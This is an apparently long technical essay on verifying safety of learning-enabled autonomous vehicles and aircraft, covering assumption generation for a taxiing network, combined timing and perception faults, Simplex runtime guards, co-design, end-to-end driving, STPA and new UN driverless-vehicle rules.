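Writing a contract for a neural network is difficult because nobody has specified what the network should do. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive the network's requirements from the rest of the system. Their example is an experimental aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from camera images, and the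 controller steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line, and its heading must stay within 35° of the line's direction.

The method works in four steps:

1. Divide the possible distances into three zones and the possible headings into three ranges, which gives nine combinations.
2. Check that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is right. In this model it is.
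3. Let the estimates be anything, and work backwards from each unsafe outcome to find the sequences of estimates that can lead there.
4. Forbid those sequences and allow all the others.

The remaining assumption is the weakest one that makes the system safe with every network that satisfies it. Any network that violates it could lead to an unsafe outcome.

A safety requirement on the network can be much easier to satisfy than a requirement for accuracy. When the aircraft is far to the right of the line and pointing farther right, the network is allowed to report three of the nine combinations of distance and heading. It can misjudge the distance if it reports the correct heading, or report a straight heading if it reports the correct side of the line, because all three estimates make the controller turn left.

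The requirement is also much smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft. In the simplest version, the requirement has seven states and the model has 99. With 101 distance zones, the requirement has 301 states and the model has 92,709. Computing the requirement for that version took 82 seconds.

This avoids circular reasoning because the network has to satisfy the requirement unconditionally. But Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that proving it does is infeasible, so they suggest a monitor that checks the estimates during operation and aborts if they violate the requirement. Using error rates from 11,108 pictures, they calculated the probability of an abort, which approached 1 over a long enough run but rose much more slowly with a more accurate network. Since an abort is almost certain eventually, the aircraft needs a way to stop without causing an accident.

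The monitor also depends on an idealized model in which each command has exactly one result, and the seven states correspond to the seven combinations of distance and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. The monitor can therefore calculate where the aircraft is from its starting position and the commands, without checking the camera against anything. A real aircraft would slip and drift, so this calculation would gradually become inaccurate. The model also waits for every estimate before it moves on, so it covers wrong estimates but not late ones.

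*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to estimate the state of a taxiing aircraft. The method produces a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and a shield allows a command only if it is acceptable for every state in the set.

### From one stretch of driving to the next

The conditions around a machine change as it moves, so engineers also need to combine results for different conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) do this with probabilities in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They divided the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones. The network put the heading in the right range in 91% of bright pictures but only 54% of dark ones.

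For each kind of light, they counted how often the network gave each estimate in each true position. They combined these frequencies with a model of the controller and aircraft, and calculated the probability of leaving the safe range over two stretches of 20 steps each. The table gives the worst case for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead:

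| Light | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All pictures pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times the true figure for a bright run and just over half the true figure for a dark one. The order of bright and dark stretches also matters, probably because an aircraft leaving a dark stretch is often off-centre and so starts the bright stretch in a worse position than usual.

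For runs of unknown length, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position that holds at the start of a stretch and still holds at the end if there has been no error. If the probability of error in any stretch that starts this way is at most ε, then the probability of at least one error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This bound doesn't assume that errors in different stretches are independent, because ε is a limit for every permitted starting condition.

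With ε at 1%, the bound for ten bright stretches is 9.6%. With ε at 30.6%, the value used for any mixture of bright and dark stretches, the bound reaches 67% after three. That is too high to support a safety claim, but it gives a designer good reason to keep the aircraft out of dark stretches.

The researchers say to take the probabilities "with a grain of salt" because their models are so simplified. One simplification is particularly important for combined failures. The model draws a new estimate at every step, using only the current position and light, so a mistake in one picture doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the next. Real perception errors tend to last from one picture to the next, so these probabilities may be too low.

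### A proof for a whole road network

Other vehicles create a larger set of circular assumptions, since each driver relies on the others to drive safely. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, resolve this circularity by induction over time. At every step, each vehicle has a free space, the part of its route it may use, and must be able to brake to a stop within it. The paper gives separate driving policies for open roads, merging and crossings.

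The proof shows that if all vehicles are in a safe state, their free spaces don't overlap and each vehicle stays inside its own during the next period, so no two can collide. The new state is also safe. Therefore vehicles that start in a safe state remain safe, however many there are and whatever route they take.

This strong result makes verification much easier because engineers can check each policy on its own. However, Bozga and Sifakis assume away many of the imperfections that cause trouble between parts. They assume that a separate module has already solved perception, that every vehicle obeys the rules, and that the farthest point a vehicle can see ahead is never nearer than a point it could see before. A bank of fog would violate this last assumption. They had not yet tested their method in a simulator.

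The time step must also be at most about 200 ms, given a lowest speed limit of 5 km/h and braking at 3.4 m/s². A controller that runs every 100 ms meets this requirement, but two misses in a row would leave an old command in force for 300 ms, so the proof would no longer apply.

Designers could cover some of these problems with extra distance. At 72 km/h, a vehicle travels 2 m further if its brake command is 100 ms late. If perception also overestimates the gap ahead by 1 m, the vehicle needs 3 m more than the ideal calculation allows. These distances simply add, so this pair of faults is easier to handle than the one that opened this section.

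### Faults with a common cause

A dangerous combination of faults may be too common to ignore even if the product of their separate probabilities is very small. Multiplying the probabilities works only if the faults are independent, and an overloaded processor, for example, can delay both perception and control.

Suppose the processor is overloaded 1% of the time. During an overload, the control task misses 10% of its deadlines and the perception network delivers 10% of its estimates late. At other times both are punctual. Each fault then affects one period in 1,000, and multiplying gives one in a million for both together. The correct calculation multiplies within each condition and then adds up the results:

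P(both) = Σ P(condition) × P(miss | condition) × P(late estimate | condition)

This gives 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. This can happen even if the two faults don't influence each other.

Multiplying probabilities causes a larger error for repeated faults. It gives three misses in a row a probability of one in a billion, or about once every 116 days at 100 periods a second. If overloads last much longer than three periods, the true probability is one in 100,000, or about once every 17 minutes.

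Faults can also share causes other than overload. Low sun can dazzle two cameras at once, and two networks trained on the same pictures may make the same mistakes, so a backup may add less protection than its designers expect. An overheated processor may slow every task it runs. Multiplying the probabilities of separate faults makes no sense when an attacker is involved, because someone who can cause two faults can cause them at the same time.

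Engineers can detect common causes if they timestamp lateness, estimation errors and security alarms with the same clock. If three teams keep separate logs, they may learn only that each fault occurs in one period in 1,000.

### Testing three faults together

Testing the parts in pairs isn't always enough either. Suppose that in every three periods of the one-number loop, the control task misses the first deadline, an intrusion detector wrongly discards the second command, and the third command gets through. Suppose also that every estimate is 20% too low.

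| Faults present | Factor per three periods | Within the limit of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline and discarded command | 0.94 | Yes |
| Missed deadline and low estimates | 0.69 | Yes |
| Discarded command and low estimates | 0.69 | Yes |
| All three | 1.09 | No |

Each fault is harmless alone and so is each pair, but the three together take the machine past its limit at the fifth step.

Published work on how timing faults, perception errors and attacks combine often covers only two of the three. Xu and colleagues simulated a car with a small and a large neural network and varied delays and estimation errors together, but they included no attacks. Zhu and colleagues discuss timing, neural networks and security in one paper but mostly analyse them separately. One of their methods connects security and timing. It adds security monitoring to a car's processors, which can make control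 tasks miss more deadlines, and limits the monitoring so that the misses don't make the control loops unstable. The calculation does not include perception errors.

Testing faults together takes more runs, but the number is manageable. Switching three faults on and off gives eight combinations, and three levels of each give 27, which a simulator can repeat in many different scenes. The runs also have to be long enough for the failure to appear. If the detector in the last example discards the third command of each cycle instead of the second, the machine still passes its limit, but not until the tenth step.

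## Should the parts be isolated, guarded or designed together?

Engineers who agree that parts can fail together still disagree about the remedy. Some want to force each part to behave as the others assume. Others accept imperfect parts and either put a simple guard over them or calculate how much imperfection the whole machine can tolerate. Companies that build end-to-end driving systems replace most of the parts with one neural network. Safety engineers who follow Nancy Leveson of MIT look for dangerous interactions before they settle on a design.

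### Enforcing the timing

In a time-triggered system, a timetable drawn up during design fixes when every task runs and when every message may use the network. The computers synchronize their clocks and follow the timetable whatever happens around them. The Austrian computer scientist Hermann Kopetz did the most to develop the idea. In an event-triggered system, the arrival of a message or a sensor reading can start a task, so a burst of events may delay everything else.

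Partitioning protects tasks that share a processor. Each function gets its own memory and a fixed share of processor time, and the operating system stops it when its share runs out. Many aircraft computers work this way under the ARINC 653 standard. In the earlier three-task example, suppose the authentication program gets stuck in a loop. If it has the highest priority on an ordinary processor, nothing else runs. On a partitioned processor, the operating system stops it after its 1 ms, and the controller and the neural network run on schedule.

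Logical Execution Time, which makes each command take effect at the start of the next period, also helps when software outlives its hardware. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues introduced it in the early 2000s with a programming language called Giotto. If a carmaker moves a program to a faster processor, the commands still take effect at the same moments, so the control engineers don't have to redo their work. Without fixed times, a faster processor could do harm by sending commands early, just as the motor in the Butterfly Attack became unstable when some of its commands arrived early.

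The best argument for enforcing the timing is that it makes other imperfections easier to tolerate. For example, the low estimates in the previous section became dangerous only when combined with missed deadlines.

The main objection is that reservations can take up a lot of processor time, because each has to cover even a task's rare, very long runs. If the network in the three-task example usually takes 8 ms but occasionally takes 20, reserving 20 ms in every 25 brings the total to 130% of the processor. A designer can reserve less, but then the network will sometimes be late. Partitioning therefore stops an overrun from delaying other tasks but does not prevent the overrun itself. That is still useful, because the team has to plan for one late task instead of three. Partitioning does not help when an estimate arrives on time but is wrong.

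### Handing control to a simpler program

Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, which he described in a 2001 article, guards a complex main controller at runtime with a monitor and a simple controller that engineers can verify, so the main controller doesn't have to be trustworthy. The main controller drives the machine in normal operation, and the monitor switches to the simple one when the machine gets close to a state from which it could no longer recover. Engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on running machines.

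The guard's protection depends heavily on when the monitor switches to the simple controller. Suppose the command in the one-number loop can range from −0.5 to 0.5 and the complex controller might issue the worst one. The state could then go from x to 1.2x + 0.5 in one period, so the guard has to take over once x passes 0.83 to keep the next state within the limit of 1.5. The simple controller can still recover from 1.5, because its strongest command reduces the state to 1.3. But if the guard runs one period late, the state can reach 2.3.

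*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) combines such a guard with partitioning. Its design uses a hypervisor, software that divides one computer between several operating systems. Neural networks run under Linux in a "rich" domain that does not need to be trusted, while the monitor and the simple controller run in a separate "safe" domain.

They first tried it on a Furuta pendulum. Once its rod is upright, the system works like this:

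1. Every 4 ms, the safe domain measures the two angles, works out how fast they are changing and sends the result to the rich domain.
2. A neural network in the rich domain computes a motor command and sends it back.
3. Every 2 ms, the monitor calculates an instability index, xᵀPx, where x is the state. The researchers chose the matrix P so that the simple controller should be able to recover from any state with an index below 1.
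4. If the index is below 1 and the network's command is fresh, the motor gets that command. If the index reaches 1 or the command is late, the simple controller takes over.
5. The simple controller keeps control until the index falls to 0.1, and then the network gets another chance.

The gap between 1 and 0.1 prevents rapid switching, which could make the pendulum unstable. In the published example, a push disturbed the pendulum and the network's commands made the disturbance worse. The monitor switched controllers, the rod recovered, and the network resumed control.

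The slowest of 10,000 measured round trips through the neural network took 3.976 ms, which leaves 0.024 ms of the 4 ms period. That margin would be alarming in a conventional design, but here the guard switches to the simple controller when a command is late, so the only effect is a brief loss of performance.

The researchers acknowledge a gap in the guarantee. One bad command could carry the pendulum past the recoverable states before the monitor's next check, so a strict guard has to predict the next state instead of testing the current one. They left the prediction out because the processor had little time to spare, their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Omitting it is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but I wouldn't accept that in a car.

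They also tested a small rover in a 20 m corridor course. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the guard limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops it until a person confirms it may continue. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard ordered a stop within one 100 ms sensing period. In another run, the researchers doubled the network's top speed from 1 to 2 m/s to imitate an attack. The rover weaved more, but the guard limited its speed near the walls and it finished the course.

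These tests show that the mechanism works on real hardware. The paper doesn't give a failure rate, because it describes sample runs and doesn't count successes and failures over many runs. Three of its seven authors also hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

### When the guard relies on the same faulty estimate

A guard can fail along with the controller it supervises if both use the same estimate. Suppose every estimate in the one-number loop is 20% too low. A guard set to switch at an estimate of 0.83 then does not switch until the true state is 1.04, and the worst command takes the machine to 1.75. If the designers know the error never exceeds 20%, they can lower the threshold to 0.67, which makes the guard safe again but causes it to interrupt the complex controller more often.

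In both of Nesti and colleagues' machines, the guard uses the same sensors as the neural network. The pendulum's sensors measure angles. The rover's are lasers that measure three distances, straight ahead and 45° to either side, which the network uses to steer. Each guard can therefore catch a network that responds badly to a correct reading, but it can't catch a wrong reading. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but leave it for others to build.

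A better guard has its own way of perceiving obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design that finds obstacles with laser measurements and ordinary geometry. That design is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With made-up values of 0.01 for k and 0.2 m for b, it is certain to detect a 70 cm obstacle from 50 m away but a 30 cm one only from 10 m. If the car must avoid 30 cm obstacles, it has to be able to stop within 10 m. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², that limits its speed to about 43 km/h, before allowing for reaction time.

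That guard can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it brakes for parked cars that aren't in the way. Bansal and colleagues let it use the lane boundaries from the learned driving system. They prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the lane and obstacle detectors pass no information to each other. To avoid the problem of the shared estimate, the guard may not use anything that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then mislead both.

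A guard that borrows the detected lanes gives less protection when both detectors fail. Suppose a lane fault and a missed obstacle each have a 50% chance of causing an unsafe command, and a lane fault has a 50% chance of misleading the guard. If both faults occur, the paper's formulas give a 75% chance of an unsafe command with no guard, 62.5% with a guard that borrows the lanes and 50% with one that doesn't.

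In simulation, Bansal and colleagues made the driving system miss a stationary obstacle, by replaying commands that it had given on an empty road. They ran each case ten times:

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system alone | 10 | 10 |
| With a guard that ignores lanes | 0 | 1 |
| With a guard that borrows lanes | 0 | 7 |

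The ten collisions don't measure how often the driving system would miss an obstacle by itself, since the researchers caused every miss. The last column is more informative, because a guard that lets the car finish only one route in ten is safe but too restrictive for a taxi company to use.

Their proof defines independence as an absence of information flow, which still allows two outputs to fail from the same cause. In the simulation, one neural network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and laser data, so low sun might have caused errors in both. The guarantee doesn't cover that case, because it assumes correct lanes and working sensors. It also assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it would not have covered the woman crossing the road in Tempe.

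A guard without its own sensor can instead act on a range of possible states, as in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. But the guarantee applies to one decision at a time. If the range contains the true state 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that it does so for 100 decisions in a row is 37%.

### Designing to one safety margin

Xu and colleagues propose calculating what the machine can tolerate before deciding how good each part has to be. Designers would agree on a safety margin for the whole machine, then choose schedules, feedback gains and neural networks together to keep the machine's deviation within that margin. Earlier "co-design" research also chose gains and schedules together, but Xu and colleagues note that it often assumed every task would meet its deadlines.

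Their approach shows how much improving one part helps the others. A team that enforces timing still has to decide how much processor time to reserve, and the calculated deviation shows what that reservation achieves. The evidence comes mostly from simulations and linear models. In one example, a schedule let five controllers share a processor that was too slow to meet all their deadlines. Xu and colleagues describe the effect of several simultaneous imperfections as an open challenge. This gap is serious because such combinations are the best reason to design the parts together.

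It is also unclear who would own the model. The calculation needs the machine's equations, the feedback gains, the pattern of missed deadlines and a limit on the estimation error, and each of these may belong to a different company. The carmaker is the natural owner because it puts the parts together and is responsible for the result. Suppliers could keep their designs secret and give the carmaker only the numbers, as in an assume-guarantee contract, but every number they leave out makes the bound looser.

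Software updates cause more trouble. Suppose the control task in the one-number loop misses two deadlines in every three, which the analysis has shown to be safe. The control team then lowers the gain from 0.55 to 0.5 for a smoother ride. With perfect timing this is harmless, since each period now multiplies the state by 0.7 instead of 0.65. With the planned misses, each three-period cycle multiplies it by 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.7, or 1.008. The loop is now unstable, but the machine doesn't pass its limit until the twentieth step, so a short test could miss the problem.

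Designers can repeat the analysis after every update. For timing this is quick, because the exact check of a finished schedule takes milliseconds. Perception can take much longer, because a new gain can invalidate the statistical bound on the estimation error, and measuring it again could take thousands of runs. Designers can also leave room for change. Xu and colleagues cite work on network schedules that can absorb unknown future messages without disturbing existing ones. But leaving this room gives up some of the savings that made co-design attractive.

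### Replacing the parts with one network

An end-to-end driving system uses one neural network trained to turn sensor data into a path or driving commands. The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco are the best argument for this approach, because useful information was lost at interfaces that people had designed. A network trained as a whole can learn to keep the information that helps it drive.

Tesla moved its city-driving software to this approach in 2024, and the British company Wayve has built its business on it. It is less clear how well the approach works without a human supervisor. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, but that count doesn't separate end-to-end systems from others.

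The main objection is that outsiders have less to check. If the network never reports a position, nobody can put a limit on its position error, and the calculations that Xu and colleagues propose need that limit. The network can also be hard to correct. TransFuser++, the network that Bansal and colleagues used, could not accept the guard's information about an obstacle, so the car could only stop. With a different planner that could accept it, tested in another simulator, the car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs.

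Supporters can reply that many of these networks do output intermediate results. TransFuser++ outputs lanes and obstacles, and the guard used the lanes. This helps, but the network doesn't necessarily steer by the lanes it outputs.

Even an end-to-end network has interfaces with other parts of the car. TransFuser++ passes its commands to a separate low-level controller. A scheduler still decides when the network runs, the brakes and steering have physical limits, and messages between computers need authentication. The car that kept stopping mid-turn had a planner that ignored how fast the steering could turn the wheels. An end-to-end network might learn that limit in training, but it would have the same problem if a later update to the steering software changed the limit.

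### Looking for unsafe interactions

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works. It has four steps, shown here for the Cruise car:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the conditions that lead to them, such as the car moving with a person underneath it.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. It includes people, so the remote assistance staff and the managers belong in it.
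3. Take each command, such as "pull over", and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each dangerous case could arise, including through wrong information.

The third step leads quickly to the scenario of a car that pulls over after hitting somebody it can't see. For the Uber car, the same step would raise the question of what happens if the brake command comes a second late and the driver isn't watching. These scenarios are easier to find after the accidents, so they don't prove that an analyst would have found them before. In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and John Thomas report that STPA has found more of the dangerous scenarios than older methods in direct comparisons, though they are not neutral judges.

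STPA covers maps, planners, supervisors and company rules, all of which the four-part description leaves out, but it doesn't calculate tolerances. For the one-number loop, an analyst would probably write down "late command while the estimate is too low". STPA wouldn't show that the loop tolerates estimates 8% too low but not 20% too low with two misses in a row.

This criticism is fair only of someone who uses STPA alone. A calculation can't include a danger that nobody has thought of, and a linear model of a car's steering, for example, has no variable for a person trapped under the car.

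### Can shared hardware keep the parts apart?

Supporters of isolation and supporters of co-design disagree partly about money. Nesti and colleagues' safe domain used one of four processor cores on the pendulum and two of four on the rover, which is a large share for programs that mostly do monitoring. They also needed several attempts to divide the rover's sensors and network ports between the two domains.

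Isolation is hardest on graphics processors. Nesti and colleagues explain that these processors make neural networks faster on average, but delays vary greatly, especially when several networks share one processor. Their own tests avoided this problem by using tiny networks, such as the pendulum's, which had 769 parameters and needed no graphics processor. The experiments therefore don't show whether the design would work as well with the large vision networks that cars use.

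A separate computer for the safety functions avoids much of this. It suits a car better than a drone, which has to lift the extra weight. Whether it saves money depends on the number of vehicles. If the second computer cost $500 (a made-up price), it would add $4 million to the cost of a fleet of 8,000 robotaxis, possibly less than the cost of a difficult proof that engineers had to repeat after every update. For a model that sells a million cars, it would add $500 million, and the proof might be cheaper.

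### How accurate does the model have to be?

Using up a machine's tolerance for missed deadlines requires an accurate model of the machine. The one-number loop assumes that the state grows by 20% a period without control. If the task meets every deadline, the loop stays stable at true growth rates up to 55%, but if it misses two in every three, the loop becomes unstable at just over 22%. The planned misses leave almost no room for error in the model, and a loaded van or a worn tyre could easily change the growth rate by more than that margin.

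Guards also need models, but cruder ones are often enough. Nesti and colleagues varied the pendulum's parameters by 5% in simulation and found no state that their monitor wrongly treated as recoverable, although they note that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. The model only has to be accurate enough to put the boundary on the safe side. A bad model then reduces performance because the guard interrupts too often, whereas an error of the same size in co-design can make the system unsafe.

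I therefore think co-design fits best where engineers know the machine well and conditions vary little, as in motor control or with a warehouse robot on a flat floor. On public roads, it needs a larger reserve than its supporters' examples include.

### Can a regulator approve one part alone?

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules deal mainly with the whole vehicle and the company behind it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the main duties in the proposal:

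- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, which auditors check.
- It tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- It writes a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task.
- It monitors the vehicles after they go on sale and reports problems.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, contrasts this with a single performance figure that every vehicle would have to reach. According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair likewise told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

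The standard of performance also applies to the whole vehicle. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that automated driving must at least match a competent human driver, a test nobody can apply to a scheduler or a feedback gain. Draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs covers normal, critical and failure situations together, whereas the component standards for road vehicles cover broken parts, poor performance and cyberattacks in separate documents. A carmaker can therefore use the guidance to address fog, forged messages and a late command that occur at the same time.

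A safety case could rest on a guard, a calculated deviation or millions of kilometres of driving, and a regulator has to judge whether the argument is good. Simulators and other test environments have to meet strict credibility criteria, which should at least expose models that don't resemble the real vehicle (UN News, 2026). UL 4600, an American safety-case standard first published in 2020, takes a similar approach. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led its development.

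The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. According to The Korea Herald, a vehicle produced in one member country of the 1958 agreement can be sold in the others without further checks. If one authority assesses a safety case poorly, many countries could therefore be affected. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition. WAM expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while a UN official told AFP they would take effect in January 2027. The agreements' different procedures may explain the discrepancy.

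China is writing mandatory standards to supplement the global rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standards will include detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, in which a person has to take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which need no person within set conditions. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

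Approving single parts can still be useful. An inspector can test a brake or check the code of a simple guard without seeing the rest of the car. Errors in learned perception, however, matter only through what the controller does with them. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls for new ways to certify systems in which perception and control are closely linked, such as an aircraft autopilot that steers by camera.

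### Which answers can be combined?

Most of them can, because each lacks something that another supplies:

| Answer | What it still needs | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced timing | A way to handle estimates that are on time but wrong | A guard with its own sensor |
| Runtime guard | Processor time that no other program can take | Partitioning |
| Co-design | A list of the dangers to calculate, and protection if the model is wrong | STPA and a guard |
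| End-to-end driving | A check that doesn't depend on the network | A guard |
| STPA | Numbers | Co-design |

A simple backup controller in its own partition would prevent the failure that opened the previous section. In that example, the control task missed two deadlines in every three, every estimate was 20% too low, and the state grew by 9.4% a cycle. The partition ensures that the backup always runs on time, so the computer can apply the backup's command instead of zero when the main controller is late. With a gain of 0.3 and the same low estimates, the backup multiplies the state by 0.96 each time it is used. A full cycle then multiplies the state by 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.76, or 0.70, and the machine settles. Without the partition, whatever delayed the main controller could delay the backup too.

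Some of these approaches conflict when combined. One of the planned schedules for the one-number loop lets the state reach 1.44 in normal operation. A guard that takes over at 0.83 would keep interrupting that schedule, and the machine would spend much of its time under the simple controller. A team that wants both has to include the guard when calculating the schedule. End-to-end driving also conflicts with co-design, which needs a stated error for each estimate that end-to-end driving doesn't provide.

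*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends "separation with coordination", meaning that the programs that plan, act, protect and recover should be independent enough to restrain one another but should share information about their uncertainty, timing assumptions and health. This seems right to me, and it is close to what Nesti and colleagues built, although their two domains exchange only measurements and commands. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also says that we still lack an analysis linking a neural network's run time, through communication and control, to the distance the machine needs to stop.
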